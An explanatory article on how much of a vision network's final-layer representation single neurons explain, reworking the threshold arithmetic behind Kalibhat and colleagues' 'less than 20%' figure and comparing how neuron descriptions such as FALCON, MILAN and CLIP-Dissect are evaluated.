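# Why single neurons explain little of an image representation, and when groups of neurons explain more

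## Neurons, directions and the representation of an image

A vision network represents an image as a long list of numbers. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) reported that people can explain less than 20% of such a list by looking at the numbers one at a time. It also reported that groups of numbers that are high on the same images were easier to explain.

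### From pixels to 2,048 numbers

Most of the networks in that comparison use the ResNet-50 design from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) by He, Zhang and colleagues. A ResNet-50 takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or about 150,000 numbers in all. It passes them through about fifty layers, most of them convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over the previous layer's output, and each grid produces one result at each position. A grid and its results make up a channel. The last convolutional block has 2,048 channels, each covering 7 by 7 positions. The network sets negative results to zero and averages each channel over its 49 positions, leaving 2,048 numbers.

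Those 2,048 numbers are the image's representation. A neuron is one place in the list, so neuron 188 has a value for every image anyone puts through the network. (Papers also write "unit", "filter" or "channel"; Kalibhat and colleagues write "feature".)

In earlier layers, researchers commonly use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) does. A channel in the first block of a ResNet-50 produces a map of 56 by 56 positions, or 3,136 numbers per image, which shows where in the picture the channel responded. Reducing the map to one number requires choosing a summary, such as the average or the maximum. In the final layer, the network has already reduced each map to one number and discarded the positions, so a middling value can come from a strong response in one corner of the picture or a weak response everywhere.

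To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a fixed set of images, called probe images, through the network and look at the ones that produce the neuron's highest values. Kalibhat and colleagues used the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. This set holds 50,000 photographs kept apart from the training images. The method cannot detect a concept that never appears in the probe images. It also captures only part of a neuron's behaviour, because it looks only at the highest values, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that a neuron's effect on the network's output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs.

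### Training with and without labels

In supervised training, every image comes with a label. He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The last layer, the classifier, turned the 2,048 numbers into 1,000 class scores. Training adjusted all the weights in small steps to raise the score of the correct class.

Self-supervised training uses no labels and creates a task from the images themselves. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a method that makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours. The network is trained to produce similar outputs for two copies of the same photograph and dissimilar outputs for copies of different ones. One crop may show a dog's head and the other its back, so the training favours whatever the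 two have in common. A small extra network converts the representation into the outputs that are compared, and users discard it after training.

Several other methods change this approach. MoCo compares new outputs with stored outputs from earlier images. BYOL and SimSiam don't use dissimilar pairs. SwAV sorts images into clusters and trains the network to predict one copy's cluster from the other copy. DINO trains one version of the network to match the output of a second, slowly changing version. Kalibhat and colleagues studied all of these methods and a supervised ResNet-50.

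Neither kind of training rewards a neuron for matching something a person could name, but the task still affects what neurons detect. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, examined a network trained to colour grey photographs and found almost no neurons that detect colours, which makes sense because its inputs had no colour.

Most research focuses on the final layer because most later users work only with its output. To tell bird species apart, for example, someone can freeze a trained network, collect the 2,048 numbers its final layer produces for each photograph, and train only a new classifier on them. Chen and colleagues evaluated their method partly in this way, and also tested it on 12 other datasets. Kalibhat and colleagues likewise say they chose this layer because a later task has access only to these numbers, so it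 can't use any information missing from them.

### Directions and subspaces

The simplest classifier of this kind gives each bird species 2,048 weights, one for each neuron, multiplies each neuron's value by its weight, and adds up the results. Such a list of weights is called a direction, and the sum is the image's value along that direction. A single neuron corresponds to the direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. A subspace consists of all the linear combinations of a few directions, and it gives several numbers per image instead of one. For example, two directions that aren't multiples of each other span a plane.

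An invented layer with only three neurons is enough to show the difference.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | "Striped" direction | "Horse-shaped" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Brown horse | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Zebra | 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The layer makes little sense one neuron at a time. Neuron 1 responds most to the striped shirt, but it responds more to the plain horse than to the striped zebra. Neuron 2 responds to the zebra but not to the shirt or the horse. Neuron 3 responds most to the horse, less to the shirt and least to the zebra.

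The weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 give (2 × 12 + 2 × 0 − 6) / 3 = 6 for the shirt, 6 for the zebra and 0 for the horse, so this direction tracks stripes. The weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 give 0 for the shirt and 6 for both animals. Each direction alone gives two of the images the same value, but the plane spanned by both directions separates all three, with the shirt at (6, 0), the horse at (0, 6) and the zebra at (6, 6). A different pair of directions could describe the same plane without changing the positions of the images relative to each other.

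The example is a bit too easy, because with three neurons and three images, some set of weights will reproduce almost any labels. The same is true of 2,048 neurons and a few hundred images. A direction therefore needs to be tested on images that weren't used to choose its weights. This is less of a concern for single neurons, because nobody chose their weights to fit a concept.

### Scoring an image against a text

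We can also compare two whole vectors, usually by their cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. In the table, the shirt scores 0.8 with the horse and about 0.32 with the zebra. The shirt is therefore more similar to the horse overall, even though it is closer to the zebra along the "striped" direction.

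CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well any image matches any text by the cosine similarity of their vectors. It has one network for images and one for text, trained together on captioned photographs so that a photograph and its caption receive similar vectors. Kalibhat and colleagues take the images that activate a neuron strongly, use CLIP to find the best-matching captions in a collection of about 400 million, and look for words that recur. They also use CLIP to decide whether a set of images belongs together. This greatly reduces the need for human labelling, but the explanations depend on a second network, and Kalibhat and colleagues concede that the method may fail on kinds of images that were absent from CLIP's training data.

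### One neuron per concept, or many

Neuron 188 in one of the self-supervised networks activates strongly for both mushrooms and water towers. Whether this is surprising depends on how one expects a network to store concepts.

With local coding, each concept has its own neuron. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), a paper on recordings from the human brain, uses a strict definition in which activity above some threshold in that neuron indicates the presence of one particular thing and nothing else. With distributed coding, one needs to measure several neurons to know whether the thing is there. It is very hard to confirm that a neuron meets the strict definition, because one would have to test it on a large fraction of all the concepts the system represents. For a vision network, 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes may well not cover enough of them.

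*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that "distributed" also has more than one meaning. Take 16 stimuli, made of four shapes in four colours. A purely local code uses 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as a red triangle. A code with four neurons for shape and four for colour uses eight, and each has a clear meaning even though none stands for a red triangle. A binary code needs only four neurons, but in general none of them means anything by itself. So a neuron that looks like a mixture when the list of concepts contains only whole objects may be simple once the list includes shapes and colours. A distributed code may also use superposition, which means storing more concepts than the layer has neurons, but it doesn't have to.

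The debate started in neuroscience, where Horace Barlow proposed a "single neuron doctrine" in 1972. *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons* summarises the doctrine as the idea that fewer and fewer cells are active at higher levels of sensory processing. The extreme case is popularly called the "grandmother cell". Researchers later turned to the information that many cells carry jointly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a result from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode an animal's task from the population after excluding every individually selective neuron. But single neurons can still be informative. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) found that, for most of the neurons studied in two visual areas of the macaque brain, a description in ordinary language was enough to generate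 new images with extreme predicted responses.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To find how many neurons in a layer have a clear meaning, researchers apply the same test to each neuron and count those that pass. The figure of less than 20% is such a count, although the phrase "of the representation space" makes it sound like a measure of content. The count gives every neuron equal weight, including those whose values hardly change from one image to the next.

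Neurons can be clear without accounting for most of the representation. A common measure of how much they account for is variance, the amount by which the numbers differ from image to image. In the invented layer above, the plane separates stripes from horses without error but contains only a third of the variance. The rest lies along a direction at right angles to the plane, where the shirt and the horse both have the value 12 and the zebra has 0.

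*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Principal components are directions chosen one after another so that each captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In one layer of 4,096 neurons, covering 80% of the variance took the 2,782 most variable neurons but only 42 principal components. Variance is an imperfect measure of importance, but it was related to the network's performance here, since in most layers deleting the top principal components hurt accuracy more than deleting the most variable neurons. Even a perfect explanation of a fifth of the neurons in such a layer would probably cover well under half of its variance.

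Neurons may not be the right unit for explaining a representation, but they are at least better than arbitrary directions. Zhou and colleagues took a layer of 256 neurons in AlexNet and replaced them with 256 random directions at right angles to each other, which loses no information because the rotation can be reversed. The layer's units then matched 80% fewer distinct human concepts. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.9% with the original layer to 51.7% after the rest of the network was retrained on the rotated one.

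Carefully chosen directions can be easier to interpret than neurons. In experiments with 481 people, described in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed participants images that strongly activated either a neuron or a learned direction, then asked them to pick out a new image with the same visual pattern. Participants did better with the learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is consistent with the earlier result, because neurons can be special without being the best available choice.

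Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a direction, as a hypothesis to test. If a neuron seems selective for stripes, researchers can check whether the rest of the layer still represents stripes without it. They can also check whether a direction over hundreds of neurons tracks stripes any better than a handful of those neurons does.

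## What the figure of less than 20 percent counts

To get the figure, Kalibhat and colleagues ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through seven ResNet-50 networks and set a very high activation threshold, α, for each network. They then counted the neurons whose values exceeded α on more than 10 photographs.

### The rule and the seven results

Before applying the threshold, they scale every image's vector to length 1 by dividing its 2,048 numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares. A neuron's scaled value therefore depends on all the other neurons. Suppose a neuron has a raw value of 10 on two photographs. If the other neurons' values have a combined length of 20 on the first photograph, the scaled value is 10 / √(10² + 20²), or about 0.45. If their combined length is 40 on the second, perhaps because the scene is more crowded, the scaled value is about 0.24. With a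 threshold of 0.34, the same raw value of 10 counts on the first photograph but not on the second.

They then pool the scaled values of all neurons on all images, about 102 million numbers per network. From these they compute the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far the numbers typically lie from the mean. The threshold is

α = mean + 16 × standard deviation

On a bell curve, practically nothing lies more than seven standard deviations above the mean. Neurons can pass a threshold of sixteen only because a few values in these networks are far larger than the rest. Kalibhat and colleagues chose this rule empirically and calculated α separately for each network because the distributions differ.

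The table gives their percentages and thresholds. The other columns follow from these by arithmetic.

| Network | Neurons that pass | Approximate count out of 2,048 | α | Share of an image's squared length at α | Most neurons that can pass on one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 0.68% | 14 | 0.27 | 7.3% | 13 |
| SwAV | 6.00% | 123 | 0.31 | 9.6% | 10 |
| SimSiam | 8.00% | 164 | 0.32 | 10.2% | 9 |
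| DINO | 16.66% | 341 | 0.14 | 2.0% | 51 |
| MoCo | 17.70% | 362 | 0.34 | 11.6% | 8 |
| SimCLR | 21.92% | 449 | 0.34 | 11.6% | 8 |
| BYOL | 25.63% | 525 | 0.24 | 5.8% | 17 |

Two of the seven networks, SimCLR and BYOL, are above 20%. Kalibhat and colleagues write "less than 20%" in the abstract but "roughly 20%" in the body, and the second wording fits the table a little better. The plain average is about 13.8%, or 16.0% without the supervised network. Neither average describes the networks well, since BYOL has almost 38 times as many passing neurons as the supervised ResNet-50.

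### How high the threshold is

The squares of the entries in a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so a neuron with a value of 0.34 accounts for 0.34², or 11.6%, of the squared length. If all neurons contributed equally, each would account for 0.05%. At most eight neurons can have a value of 0.34, because eight account for 92% of the squared length and a ninth would bring the total above 100%.

This limit applies to each image separately and doesn't force the explained share to be low. For all 2,048 neurons to pass, each would need to exceed α on 11 photographs. Even if no two neurons exceeded α on the same photograph, that would take 22,528 photographs, less than half of the validation set. The low shares therefore result from how these networks distribute their highest values.

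The thresholds differ because some networks spread their activity more evenly than others. Since the 2,048 squares in each vector add up to 1, the average square is 1/2048, and the same average holds for the pooled numbers from all images. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. So in every one of these networks

mean² + standard deviation² = 1/2048 ≈ 0.00049

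A network with a higher mean must have a lower standard deviation. If every neuron had the same value on every image, the standard deviation would be zero, and the mean and α would both be about 0.022. If a handful of neurons held nearly all the activity on each image, α would be about 0.35. The highest possible α under the formula is √(257/2048), or 0.354, and all seven reported thresholds are below it.

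We can calculate the mean and standard deviation from each threshold because we have two equations for the two unknowns. SimCLR's α of 0.34 implies a mean of roughly 0.008 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.021. DINO's α of 0.14 implies a mean of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.007. So most of SimCLR's values are close to zero and a few are large, while a typical DINO value is within about a third of the mean.

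DINO's neurons did not face an easier test, because the seven networks' thresholds are equally high when measured from the mean instead of from zero. A neuron at the threshold is 16 standard deviations above the mean, so its squared distance from the mean is 256 times the squared standard deviation. On an average image, the squared distances of all 2,048 neurons add up to 2,048 times the squared standard deviation. The squared distance of a neuron at the threshold is one eighth of that total in every network.

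The ratio changes with the width of the layer. A ResNet-18, a smaller network in the same family, has 512 neurons in its final layer, so a single neuron at the threshold would account for half of an average image's squared distance. If the activity were concentrated in few neurons, α could reach 0.71, and only one neuron could pass the threshold on any given image. Under this rule, a lower share in a narrower layer wouldn't show that its neurons are less clear.

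### High peaks and clear meanings

The rule has little to do with whether a neuron has a clear meaning. Suppose a network has 2,048 neurons, each standing for exactly one thing that people can name, and each photograph turns on 20 of them equally strongly and leaves the rest at zero. Every active neuron then has a value of 1/√20, or about 0.22. This is below the threshold of about 0.35, so no neuron passes and the explained share is 0%. If each photograph turned on only seven neurons, their values would be about 0.38, and every neuron active on more than 10 photographs would pass, even though the neurons' meanings would be no clearer than before.

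A neuron can also pass the threshold without having a clear meaning. Kalibhat and colleagues write that the threshold alone "may not guarantee explainability", and give examples from DINO. The photographs that strongly activate neuron 763 include fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and those for neuron 1927 include rockets and morel mushrooms. Both neurons are above the threshold on enough photographs, but the researchers could find no shared property in either set. They do not report how many such neurons there are. They call a neuron explainable only if it passes the threshold and its images are recognisably related, so the percentages in the table are upper limits on what they would call explainable.

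They also argue that the neurons below the threshold really are harder to explain, because the images that most activate each neuron don't resemble each other. They base this on looking at the images, and show a few examples from DINO. If the same is true of nearly all the neurons below the threshold, the limit also holds for other reasonable tests. The figure is too low if many of these neurons have a clear meaning.

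The best evidence that the method misses neurons with clear meanings comes from a layer where those meanings are known in advance. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) ran the official code of Kalibhat and colleagues on the first 100 outputs of a ResNet-50's classifier, again using the ImageNet validation photographs. Training ties each of these outputs to one class; output 1, for example, stands for the goldfish. The code produced explanations for only 11 of the 100.

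The paper's own method explained 99. It takes the 50 photographs that activate a neuron most, keeps the 36 most alike, and asks GPT-4V, a model that accepts images and text, what they have in common. GPT-4V described the photographs for the tench output as "people holding fish", and those for three species of shark all as "sharks". I don't think 99 is a better estimate of the explained share, because a method that always starts from the top 50 photographs will produce a description for almost any neuron.

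The 11 is more informative because it shows that neurons with a known meaning can fail. But it doesn't re-measure the 0.68% in the table, since the classifier's outputs are a different layer, whose values can also be negative.

### Share of neurons, share of variance, share of usefulness

A fifth of the neurons could hold almost any proportion of what a representation contains. In SimCLR, 449 neurons pass. Each must have at least 11.6% of the squared length on at least 11 photographs, but may be at zero on all the others. The minimum they could hold together is therefore 449 × 11 × 0.116, or about 570, out of a total squared length of 50,000 for all the photographs. That minimum is only about 1.1% of the total, but the passing neurons could also hold most of it.

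Variance is different again, because it leaves out whatever is the same for every image. In DINO, a mean of 0.021 across all neurons implies that close to 90% of the squared length comes from the neurons' average values, which don't help to tell one image from another. The remaining tenth or so is variance, and the explained share doesn't show how much of it belongs to the 341 neurons that pass. Dey and colleagues found that 42 principal components in AlexNet covered as much variance as 2,782 neurons, which suggests that counting neurons is a poor way to estimate how much variance they carry.

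The count also doesn't measure how useful the neurons are for a later task. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues trained a new classifier on only a random subset of neurons from the final layer of a supervised ResNet-50. With 20% of the neurons, its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was within 5% of the full layer's. Different random subsets gave very similar results. Large enough random subsets also did about as well as the same number of top principal components.

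The number of neurons needed depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues picked neurons at random and measured how many they needed to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy. They needed about 10% of the neurons for CIFAR-10 and for a set of pet breeds, 50% for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and 80% for a set of 102 kinds of flower. An explained share of 20% could therefore correspond to nearly all of the useful information for one task and much less for another. Neurons with high peaks may do better or worse than randomly picked ones.

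An earlier paper by much the same group provides some evidence on that. In *Measuring Self-Supervised Representation Quality for Downstream Classification using Discriminative Features*, Kalibhat, Narang and colleagues (2022) used a weaker threshold of four standard deviations above the mean of each image's own vector. By the same arithmetic as before, a neuron at this threshold has at most 0.8% of the squared length. They ranked neurons by the number of training photographs in which each exceeded the threshold, and kept those in the middle of the ranking.

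Classifiers trained on these neurons did better than classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and removing up to 40% of the layer in this way reduced accuracy only slightly. One of the middle neurons in SimCLR responds to stripes. In a test on MoCo, neurons from either end of the ranking did worse than those from the middle. So high values on very few images are not, by themselves, a good sign that a neuron is useful.

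### How the figure would move

Lowering the threshold can only increase the number of neurons that pass. At a threshold of zero, nearly every neuron would pass, since it would need only a positive value on 11 photographs. At about 48 standard deviations above the mean, no SimCLR neuron could pass, because α would be greater than 1. Kalibhat and colleagues report one share for each network, at a threshold of 16, so their table doesn't show how much the shares would rise at 12 or 8. Hoang and colleagues also note that the proportion of neurons the method explains depends on the threshold.

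Adding more photographs of the same kind would also raise the share, because the rule requires a fixed number of images rather than a fixed proportion. A neuron that exceeds α on one photograph in 10,000 would do so about five times in the validation set, which is too few to pass, but about 128 times in the 1.28 million training photographs, which is enough. The threshold would barely change, since the mean and standard deviation don't depend on the number of photographs.

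The size of the validation set makes it hard for neurons that respond to narrow concepts to pass. The set has 50 photographs of each class, so a neuron that responds to a single class must exceed α on at least 11 of them. A neuron for something that appears in only eight photographs can't pass, however clear its meaning.

The rule may not suit other kinds of network either. The final values in a ResNet are never negative, but in vision transformers, a newer design, they can be. In the 2022 paper, Kalibhat and colleagues note that a low value in a vision transformer may be as closely related to a concept as a high one, and that most of the values in a vector need not be near zero. A count of high peaks would leave out neurons that are informative when their values are low.

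### The supervised network

Only about 14 neurons pass in the supervised ResNet-50, compared with about 525 in BYOL. The gap between the supervised network and the others must come from the very highest values, because overall unevenness in activity can't explain it. The supervised network's threshold of 0.27 implies a mean of about 0.015 and a standard deviation of about 0.016, compared with 0.017 and 0.014 for BYOL. Either the supervised network produces fewer very high values, or a few neurons produce them repeatedly.

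The 2022 paper also found that high peaks are less useful for predicting correct classification in supervised networks. It scored each image by how far its strongly active middle-ranked neurons rose above the image's mean, then used the score to predict whether a classifier would label the image correctly. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, these predictions rated 57 to 65 for eight self-supervised ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, but only 54 for a supervised one.

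The supervised neurons can still be meaningful. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested verbal descriptions of 50 random neurons from the final layer of a supervised ResNet-50. They generated new images from each description and compared the neuron's values on these images with those on ordinary photographs. With the two best labelling methods, the neuron's value was higher on the generated image about 95% of the time, though a third method did no better than chance. If 0.68% of neurons pass the threshold, a random sample of 50 will usually include none that do.

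So most of these neurons respond to something a short description can capture. They may also respond to other things. For example, a description of DINO's neuron 188 as "mushroom" could score well in this test even though the neuron also responds to water towers. Kalibhat and colleagues extracted concepts from randomly chosen neurons in several layers of the supervised network, and list 91 interpretable groups for its final layer. Since they tested only one supervised network, we can't tell from the 0.68% whether training with labels generally has this effect or whether other details of the training matter more.

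### Later re-runs

No one appears to have published a re-measurement of all seven networks. Besides the test on classifier outputs by Hoang and colleagues, the closest work is a partial re-run by Kopf and colleagues on a supervised ResNet-18. They kept the original requirement of more than 10 strongly activating images and added the filter that Kalibhat and colleagues use for groups, which requires the images to be similar to each other as measured by CLIP. In three successive stages of the network, 7 of 128, 5 of 256 and 15 of 512 neurons qualified, or about 5%, 2% and 3%.

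In the re-run, as in the original, few supervised neurons qualify. But the extra filter makes the test stricter, and the layers have far fewer than 2,048 neurons, so the percentages neither confirm nor contradict the 0.68%. Kopf and colleagues found the filters too restrictive for their own purpose because fewer than 50 neurons were left to sample from. For their main comparison, they set both filters to zero, which made every neuron eligible for a description.

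## How a neuron is described in words, and how good the descriptions are

Kalibhat and colleagues describe the neurons that pass the threshold using FALCON (Automatic Feature Explanation using Contrasting Concepts), which turns the photographs that strongly activate a neuron into a short list of words. It needs no labelled images, and nobody has to write the description.

### From photographs to captions

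FALCON collects the probe images on which the neuron exceeds α and crops each one to the region that drives the neuron. It finds this region with GradCAM, which weights each channel's map in a convolutional layer by the neuron's sensitivity to that channel, then adds the maps to make a heat map. A neuron in the final layer of a ResNet averages a single channel, so it is sensitive only to that channel. If GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, as it usually does, the heat map is that channel's 7 by 7 map. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart in the image, which is fine enough to separate a dog from the lawn behind it but too coarse to outline small details.

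CLIP then compares each crop with the captions in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and FALCON keeps the five closest. Eleven photographs yield 55 captions, all taken from other pictures. Kalibhat and colleagues also tried BLIP-2, a model that writes new captions. Across 91 neurons, raters preferred the explanations from LAION captions 58% of the time and those from BLIP-2 captions 42%.

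FALCON extracts nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives from the captions. It drops terms that contain digits or special characters, and words such as "photo" and "background" that could apply to almost any picture.

### Scoring the words

Each remaining word w gets a Word Score:

Word Score(w) = (1/n) × the sum, over the n crops, of the highest similarity between the crop and any of its five captions that contain w

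A crop contributes zero if none of its captions contains the word. The invented example below uses three crops of wheels and shows the best similarity for each word.

| Word | Crop 1 | Crop 2 | Crop 3 | Word Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheel | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| car | 0.36 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| rusty | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.07 |

If crop 1 had a second caption containing "wheel", with a similarity of 0.33, the score would stay the same because only the best caption counts. FALCON uses a cut-off of 0.08, so it would drop "rusty".

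The score combines how often a word turns up with how well its captions fit. If all captions had a similarity of about 0.35, a word would need to turn up for about 23% of the crops to reach 0.08. If half of a neuron's crops showed mushrooms and the other half water towers, both words would score about 0.17 and stay on the list. This is an advantage over methods that give only one concept per neuron, but one can't tell from the words alone whether the neuron responds to either thing or only to both together.

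### Removing words that also fit quiet images

One neuron responds strongly to komondors, large white dogs with coats that hang in cords. Its highest-scoring words are "white", at 0.37, and "dog", at 0.30, followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded", with scores from 0.29 down to 0.16. "White" and "dog" fit the komondor photographs, but they also fit many photographs that the neuron barely responds to.

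To find such words, FALCON looks for probe images that give the neuron a below-average value but whose vectors are otherwise close to the average vector of the strongly activating images, with a dot product of at least 0.7. FALCON captions these images without cropping them and discards every word it extracts from the captions, regardless of the word's earlier score. For the komondor neuron, this removes "white" and "dog" and leaves "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". For a neuron in SimCLR, the images show other vans and similar vehicles, and the remaining words include "ambulance" and "side".

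The shorter list distinguishes the neuron's images from similar ones better, but it can be harder to understand. Someone who doesn't know the word "komondor" could mistake "shaggy, coat, corded" for a description of clothing.

### Two studies with human raters

In the first study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a neuron's cropped images beside similar images that activated it only weakly, along with FALCON's six best words. Three people judged each word. Precision is the share of words that the raters considered related to the first set of images but not the second. It was 94.62% for the top word and 84.23% for all six. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 93 neurons, which would mean that 88 of the 93 top words and 470 of all 558 words met this criterion.

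The ranking is somewhat informative, since by the same calculation only 77% of the sixth-ranked words counted as related. The recall figures are much less informative. Recall is the share of all related words that appear among the first few, and at six words it is 100% by construction, because the raters saw only six. At five words it is 84.68%, close to the 83.3% expected from choosing five of the six at random. The study could not detect a concept that FALCON had missed.

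The paper is also inconsistent about what the raters did. According to the main text, they chose the related words, but according to a table caption, they chose the unrelated ones. The scoring rule fits the caption, because a word counted as unrelated if at least 65% of the raters (two out of three) chose it. If the caption is right, a word counted as related by default, and a rater who clicked on nothing would have raised the precision.

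The raters' choices overlapped by 79% on average, not much more than the 73% or so expected if two people each accepted 84% of the words at random.

The second study compared FALCON with two older methods on 115 neurons. Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list of concepts by comparing a neuron's maps with hand-drawn outlines. MILAN, from 2022, uses a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions, and looks for the description with the highest value of

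log p(description | the neuron's image regions) − λ × log p(description)

The second term penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raters chose FALCON's words as the best explanation 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%.

The size of this lead is partly due to the question raters were asked. They had to pick the words that best described the strongly activating images but not the look-alikes, and FALCON had already used look-alikes to remove words, while the other two methods had no such step. Both studies also used only neurons that FALCON had selected as explainable, so we can't tell from the results how good its words would be for the rest of the layer.

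### Fitting the top images and predicting the neuron

A description that perfectly fits the images that activate a neuron most can still describe the neuron poorly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only for pets. The probe images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat.

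| Description | Active images that fit | Fitting images that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

The overlap is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. Someone who sees only the images that activate the neuron can judge only the first column of numbers, where "animal" scores as well as "pet" despite being too broad. The next column gives full marks to "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, so only the overlap identifies "pet" as the best description.

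FALCON's look-alikes partly protect it from the first fault. If the bear were among them, the method would probably discard "animal". But the look-alikes are only images that resemble the top ones across the other neurons. For the komondor neuron, they will mostly be other dogs, which can show that "dog" is too broad. They are unlikely to include a corded rug, so neither the contrast step nor the raters would detect it if "corded" were also too broad.

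Oikarinen and colleagues used the two faults to test the scores that researchers use to evaluate descriptions. They started with correct labels for which inputs contain the concept. In one test they removed half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of the 18 scores they tried on vision and language networks, only five passed, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation between labels and activity.

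Most human studies measure the share of active images that fit the description, but this share never fell when false labels were added. Another test measured how well each score separates right from wrong descriptions for neurons with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88 and the share of active images that fit averaged 0.67.

### Tests with generated images

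Kopf and colleagues generate images from a description and check whether they activate the neuron, which ratings of top images don't test. But a description that is too narrow can still score well. If a neuron responds to all cats, images of black cats will activate it, so "black cat" will get an excellent score. Both of their scores failed the test with missing labels. A low score is more informative than a high one, because even an incomplete description should score well if what it does say is correct.

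On a supervised ResNet-18, FALCON's descriptions scored around 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65 on the final layers of six networks. CLIP-Dissect, a method from 2023, scored between 0.78 and 0.95 on the same layers. It uses CLIP to compare the probe images with a fixed vocabulary, here the 20,000 most common English words plus the names of the dataset's classes. It then picks the word most strongly associated with the neuron's top images, penalizing words that fit images in general.

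These results may differ from the human ratings, in which FALCON clearly beat MILAN, because the two tests used different neurons. Kopf and colleagues switched off FALCON's filters and chose neurons at random, so they probably included many that the filters would normally exclude. Some of MILAN's descriptions, such as "white areas" and "nothing", are also hard to turn into a picture. The low scores show that FALCON's descriptions are unreliable for arbitrary neurons in this network, but the test didn't measure how reliable they are for the few neurons FALCON would select.

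Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, suspect that cropping is the cause, because a crop can be misleading without its surroundings. Their evidence is that Describe-and-Dissect, which also captions crops, had the lowest average score on generated images of the four methods they compared, at 0.76. But when they measured correlation over all photographs, it came second and beat CLIP-Dissect. Perhaps cropping leads to broad descriptions, which score poorly when a generator has to draw one typical example but do better over a whole dataset.

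LINE describes a neuron by proposing concepts and testing them on it. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average value on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the scores to propose another concept, usually ten times. For one neuron, the search started from ImageNet classes such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more. On average, for 25% of neurons, a concept from the language model scored higher than any in the starting vocabulary.

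LINE is also weaker on neurons that respond to several unrelated things, because its search may follow only one of them. Zaigrajew and colleagues did some checks by editing photographs. When they removed a volcano from a picture, the value of a "volcano" neuron fell to nearly zero. This is good evidence that the volcano mattered in that picture, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds only to volcanoes.

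### Tests over the neuron's whole range

The most demanding test is whether a description predicts a neuron's high, middling and low activations. This is expensive because someone has to decide whether the description fits each probe image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people label the whole ImageNet validation set for one description of one neuron would cost about $600.

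The raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them as containing the concept, but would also wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

Showing raters only 90 images per description reduced the cost to $0.72. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates which images contain the concept. Images that probably contain it and activate the neuron are more likely to be selected, so the calculation gives them less weight. SigLIP's estimates can also help correct the raters' mistakes.

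They used this method to test five ways of describing neurons, on 100 neurons from a late layer of each of two supervised networks. The average correlations between description and activity ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, with CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so even 0.19 means less than 4%. The remaining rater errors probably lower these numbers, and so does the format, since a yes-or-no label can't capture gradual changes in a neuron's activity. Even so, these descriptions leave most of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained.

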